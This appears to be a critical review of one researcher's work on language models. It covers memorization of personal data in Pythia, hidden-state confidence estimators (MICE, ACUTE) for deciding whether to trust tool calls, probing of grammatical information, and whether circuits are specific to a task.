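The largest model, Pythia-6.9b, reproduced 13.6 percent of the items exactly, and the smallest, Pythia-160m, reproduced 2.7 percent. Subramani and colleagues conclude that larger models parrot more. The trend is clear up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the largest model reproduced no more email or IP addresses than the second largest. The two differ only by four phone numbers, and the number of phone numbers reproduced shows no consistent link with model size.

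The effect of longer training is less clear. In their abstract, Subramani and colleagues write that memorization increases with the amount of training, but their experiment does not show this. They compared versions of Pythia-6.9b from 70,000 training steps, about halfway, to the end at 143,000, using a score that gives credit for partial matches:

ParrotScore = 1 − d/n

Here n is the length of the real item and d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the real item. A ten-digit phone number with two wrong digits scores 0.8. The average score stayed about the same throughout.

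That is odd if the score measures memorization. Pythia models go through the Pile roughly once, so at the halfway point the model had not yet been trained on many of the documents. Perhaps many items also occur elsewhere in the Pile. But a model can also raise its score by guessing, for instance that an address ends in ".com" or that an employee's address uses the company's domain.

Guessing is less likely to produce a complete address, so the exact matches are better evidence. But a model could sometimes copy an address that had already appeared in the prompt. Subramani and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and they did not run the same test on documents outside the models' training data.

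The 13.6 percent figure is also not an estimate of how much of the Pile's personal information the model memorized. The sample is small and covers only email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers. Phone numbers make up a much larger share of the sample than of the Pile, which lowers the overall rate. The Pythia models date from 2023, are small by current standards and were not trained as chat assistants, so the results cannot be applied to today's commercial models.

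Subramani and colleagues chose Pythia because few other model families offer several sizes, versions from different stages of training, and open training data. OLMo also offers all three, but they left it out because the Dolma team had already filtered its training data.

They recommend that developers aggressively filter and anonymize training data, and cite 2025 work by Borkar and colleagues as evidence that filtering helps. Their own experiment does not test this recommendation, since every model was trained on the same unfiltered corpus. Comparing Pythia with OLMo might have given a first indication of whether filtering helps.

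A better argument for the recommendation is that filtering seems to have few drawbacks. Only about one in five of the strings their detectors flag as phone numbers in the Pile is real, but replacing a product number with a placeholder does little damage. Soldaini and colleagues found that their handling of personal information made no difference to their test models' performance. They expected this because so few documents were affected, so a filter that changed many more documents would need its own test.

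## Doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft and Google

Subramani began his PhD under Diab in August 2023. According to his CV, he was a teaching assistant in 2024 for graduate courses on large language models and advanced natural language processing, and gave a lecture on steering vectors in the latter. He has mentored two master's students, Ghate and Jiarui Liu, and volunteers in the university's mentoring programs for undergraduates, doctoral students and applicants.

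From June to August 2024, Subramani interned with the Semantic Machines team at Microsoft Research, advised by Sam Thomson and Yu Su. In the spring 2026 version of his homepage, he writes that he spent the "past two summers" with that team and with Google's cloud AI research team, which puts the Google internship in summer 2025. His Bluesky profile also lists him as a student researcher at Google.

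One of his doctoral papers, *SimBA* (2025), is about evaluation. Subramani, Alfredo Gomez and Diab found that a small subset of a benchmark's datasets can represent the whole benchmark. One of 16 datasets was enough for HELM, and 21 of 74 for BigBenchLite. Most of his other doctoral papers are about what a model's hidden states reveal, particularly whether they show when its output is wrong.

### Why calibration is not enough

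A language model connected to software tools can take actions as well as write text. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks to remove a file called slash.txt and a model that responds with a command to delete the whole file system. Before a program runs such a command, it needs an estimate of how likely the command is to be correct, which a confidence estimator provides.

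An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the output is correct. Of all the tool calls it rates at 25 percent, about a quarter should be right. Language models give a probability for whatever they write, the product of the probabilities of the tokens, but this "raw confidence" is often badly calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups outputs with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

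An estimator can have zero calibration error and still be useless. Suppose a model's tool calls are right 60 percent of the time. Running a right call scores 1, running a wrong one scores −2, and doing nothing scores 0. An estimator that always outputs 60 percent is perfectly calibrated. But running a call with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, so a program that relies on this estimator never runs any calls.

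Suppose a second estimator sorts the calls into two equal groups and accurately rates one at 90 percent and the other at 30 percent. A call in the first group earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. The program runs only that group, so it earns an average of 0.35 per call over the whole set. Only the second estimator is useful, although both have a calibration error of zero.

If a correct tool call gains 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, a call that is correct with probability p is worth running when p − (1 − p)c is above zero, or when p is above c/(1 + c). Subramani and colleagues used this threshold to define a metric, expected tool-calling utility, which is the average number of points a program gains per call if it runs every call above the threshold. They report it at low risk (a penalty of 1/9 and a threshold of 10 percent), medium risk (1 and 50 percent) and high risk (9 and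 90 percent).

### MICE: comparing the layers

Subramani developed MICE, short for model-internal confidence estimators, at Microsoft and presented it in 2025 at NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference. He and his coauthors guessed that an answer deserves more trust if it forms gradually over the model's layers than if it changes drastically in the last few.

The model first writes a tool call as usual. MICE then uses the "logit lens", which feeds the hidden states from an earlier layer straight into the model's output layer, to see what the call would look like at that point. The researchers asked a 32-layer Llama model for the date one year after October 15, 2022. The result was gibberish at layers 5 and 15, contained words from the question by layer 25, and resembled a tool call at layer 31. Layer 32 gave the finished call, which adds 365 days to the date.

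A separate language model rates how similar each of the 31 earlier strings is to the final one. A small classifier, trained on calls already marked right or wrong, uses these ratings and the raw confidence to estimate the probability that the call is right. This probability is the new confidence.

The test data, called STE, consists of synthetic English requests for 50 tools. The researchers used three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave them eight worked examples with each request. They trained the classifiers on 1,500 calls and tested them on 750. A call had to match the dataset's answer exactly, so an equivalent call in a different form counted as wrong. For Llama 3 8B, they report:

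| Confidence estimator | Calibration error | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Histogram | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Kernel regression | 0.039 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.356 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

The histogram and kernel methods correct the raw confidence by checking how often earlier calls with similar confidence were right. This fixes the calibration, but at high risk both methods score zero, the same as a program that never acts. MICE has about the same calibration error but still finds some calls worth running. Its random forest version did significantly better than both methods at medium risk on all three models, and at high risk on two of them.

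The gains are small in absolute terms. Four methods have identical low-risk scores, probably because they ran every call. If so, the model was right about 42 percent of the time, and a perfect estimator would score 0.42 at any level of risk. MICE scores about a quarter of that at medium risk and 6 percent of it at high risk.

Subramani and colleagues also write that MICE generalizes to tools it has not seen. They trained it on 49 tools, tested it on the fiftieth, and repeated this for every tool. It did about as well as the simpler histogram and kernel recalibration methods, even though those were trained on all 50. MICE therefore still works on a new tool, but it no longer beats those methods. At high risk, the random forest scored slightly below zero on all three models, which is worse than never acting.

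There is also little evidence for the original guess about gradual answers. Raw confidence was the most important input to both classifiers, and the researchers saw no clear pattern in the weights given to the layers. With logistic regression, raw confidence alone did about as well as the full set of inputs. The random forest did better with the layers, and the second half helped more than the first, but this doesn't show that it was responding to how gradually the answer formed.

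The method also takes a lot of compute because the separate language model has to run once for every layer. Subramani and his coauthors on the follow-up paper estimate that this makes each request 40 to 50 times slower if the two models are the same size.

Meanwhile, Subramani was working on a simpler approach with Diab and two students. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) found on six models that a classifier could predict whether an answer was correct with about 75 percent accuracy, using the activations at the answer's first token. On one of their two datasets, however, always guessing the more common outcome was right 57 to 74 percent of the time.

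### ACUTE: using the activations directly

In *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), Subramani, Goyal and colleagues dropped both the decoding from each layer and the second language model. Subramani wrote the paper with researchers from Google and Scale AI, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

The basic version of ACUTE averages the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of the output and trains a random forest to predict from this average whether the output is correct. Another version uses every layer. A model with 50 layers of 4,000 numbers each would give the classifier 200,000 inputs, so the researchers use principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, to reduce each layer to 20 numbers, or 1,000 in all. The random forest adds negligible time. It took 0.00007 seconds to assess a tool call that a model with 30 billion parameters took about 16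 seconds to write.

The paper also introduces a new metric, EURO, or expected utility renormalized by the oracle. It depends on two quantities: how much better it is to trust a correct output than to reject it, and how much better it is to reject a wrong output than to trust it. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 1 − u and u, and u turns out to be the confidence threshold for trusting an output. The score is

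EURO = [(1 − u) × correct outputs trusted + u × wrong outputs rejected] / [(1 − u) × all correct outputs + u × all wrong outputs]

A perfect estimator, the "oracle", scores 1, and one that gets every decision wrong scores 0. In the earlier example, accepting a right call gains 1 and rejecting a wrong one saves 2, so u is two-thirds. Out of 100 calls, the estimator with two groups accepts 45 right calls and rejects 35 wrong ones, for a score of 0.82. The estimator that always outputs 60 percent rejects everything, including all 40 wrong calls, and scores 0.57.

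At any given threshold, EURO and the older metric rank estimators in the same order, because both depend on the same weighted sum of correct outputs trusted and wrong outputs rejected. In the retrospective, Subramani presents EURO as an improvement because the older metric assumed that doing nothing always earns zero. EURO mainly adds a fixed scale from 0 to 1, which makes tasks easier to compare but also makes weak estimators look respectable, as the 0.57 shows.

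Subramani and colleagues tested ACUTE on six models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), tool calls (APIGen) and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers (SCITLDR). The table gives their averages over the six models, with calibration error first and then EURO averaged over all thresholds:

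| Estimator | MMLU | APIGen | SCITLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.17 / 0.72 | 0.22 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.66 |
| Histogram | 0.11 / 0.77 | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.77 |
| Kernel regression | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.77 |
| ACUTE, best late layer | 0.07 / 0.83 | 0.07 / 0.87 | 0.08 / 0.77 |
| ACUTE, all layers compressed | 0.08 / 0.81 | 0.06 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.78 |

ACUTE's clearest gain is on tool calls, where it scores 0.88. The histogram and kernel methods score 0.78, barely above the 0.777 of an estimator that gives the model's average accuracy for every call. On one Gemma model, ACUTE did better with 25 training examples than either the histogram or kernel method did with 1,000.

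On tool calls, simple recalibration has a calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 for the versions of ACUTE. Subramani and colleagues report that such differences are not statistically significant and that recalibrating ACUTE's output generally reduces its error.

On summaries, the score improves only from 0.77 to 0.78. The task is also a poor test of trust because a summary counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary. A false summary could therefore pass, and an accurate one in different words could fail.

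The late-layer scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers reported the best layer and had no separate validation data for choosing it. The compressed version avoids this problem and does about as well. The researchers trained and tested each estimator on the same task, and on MMLU on the same subject, so the results don't show whether an estimator trained on one task or subject can be trusted on another.

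ACUTE won an outstanding paper award, probably from the LTI Student Research Symposium, an event at Subramani's own institute, rather than from ICML. On his homepage, he announces it in the same sentence as a best paper award for one of his studies with Michael Li, and that sentence ends with the symposium's name.

### What the layers contain

Confidence estimators use a model's hidden states without explaining them. Subramani's two studies with Li, who was then also at Carnegie Mellon, are closer to basic research on a model's internals.

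In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied where language models represent a word's identity (walk or jump) and its grammatical form (walk or walked). They examined 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. At each layer, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict either the word's identity or its form from the hidden state.

Grammatical form was easy to read at every layer, with 90 to 100 percent accuracy in English. Accuracy for the word itself began at 80 to 100 percent and fell in later layers, most sharply in Turkish, from 95 to 25 percent. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical information because it limits what can come next, and lose the exact word as the hidden state takes in more context.

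They also trained probes on random labels to see how much a probe could memorize. For grammatical form, the real labels were far easier to learn than the random ones. For word identity, there was almost no difference, so those probes may have memorized individual forms such as "walked" without finding anything that connects them to "walk". Word identity is also a harder task, since there are many more words than grammatical forms, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap.

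Li and Subramani also steered grammatical form, for example from "jumped" to an "-ing" form, using the difference between two average hidden states, much as Subramani had steered sentiment in 2022. This usually worked, but they measured success with one of their own linear probes, not with the text the model wrote. Moving a hidden state toward the average of a class tends to change how a probe trained to recognize that class labels it, so the experiment provides little evidence about control over the model's output.

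### Are circuits specific to a task?

Other researchers try to explain a model's behavior by finding its circuits, which are small sets of components thought to be responsible for the model's performance on a task. They usually check that removing a circuit damages performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) added two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same components matter across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts its own task more than other tasks.

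The six tasks include addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. An early version of the study, summarized on Subramani's homepage, covered seven models. The version online in October 2026 covers five, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and adds an analysis of individual neurons. It still lists Subramani at Carnegie Mellon, while Li has moved to Northeastern University.

Li and Subramani paired each question with a slightly altered one that had a different answer. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if each component behaved as it did on the altered question. The top 10 percent of components formed the circuit for that example, and those that appeared in the circuits for at least half of 1,000 examples formed the circuit for the task. They removed a circuit by setting its components to zero, then measured accuracy on 200 new questions.

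They did this for large components, namely attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and for the individual neurons inside those blocks. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

| Components | Scoring method | Share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
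| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Removing one task's circuit harms performance on another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are much more task-specific, but few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next.

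Part of the overlap between large-component circuits follows from their size. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, so a circuit with 10 percent of them has about 23 components. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these are feed-forward blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks, so any two circuits of this size must share most of their components, whatever the tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six task circuits share 17 components, including 14 of the model's 28 feed-forward blocks. This supports Li and Subramani's conclusion that heads and blocks are too coarse a unit for isolating a task.

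In one exception, they removed only the addition circuit's components that were not in the circuit it was paired with, and the model lost 95 percent of its accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

A bigger problem for the circuits approach is that the two scoring methods find different circuits for the same task. Those circuits overlap by only 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. A circuit found for addition may therefore reflect the scoring method as much as the model.

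### The case against black boxes

In the retrospective, Subramani argues that as language models grew, researchers increasingly treated them as black boxes and judged them by their behavior alone. He considers this inadequate now that models use external tools and make decisions in medium- and high-stakes settings. In his view, researchers have to understand and use a model's internals, both to control what it does and to know when to trust it. Using internals this way is often called actionable interpretability, which he names on his homepage as one of his two main interests.

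His confidence estimators support part of this case by showing that hidden states contain information about correctness that the model's own probability leaves out. But the histogram and kernel methods they beat use only that probability. Subramani and his coauthors did not compare MICE or ACUTE with stronger methods that use only the model's outputs, such as asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. ACUTE also gives no reason for the probability it produces. Its random forest, which takes 1,000 compressed numbers as input, is useful but leaves the model almost as hard to interpret as before.

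The circuits study also matters for control, the other part of his case. If each task had its own circuit, engineers could find the components behind an unwanted behavior and change them without affecting anything else. Li and Subramani found evidence against this for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and they warn that editing a model's weights to change one fact may affect other behavior. Engineers could make more precise changes by targeting neurons, but they would need to know which neurons matter for inputs the model has not yet seen.

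Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that shift hidden states, such as steering. ACUTE reads whole hidden states, so it doesn't depend on locating a task either. The study therefore suggests that reading and adjusting hidden states is a more promising route to the control Subramani wants than removing or editing parts of the network.
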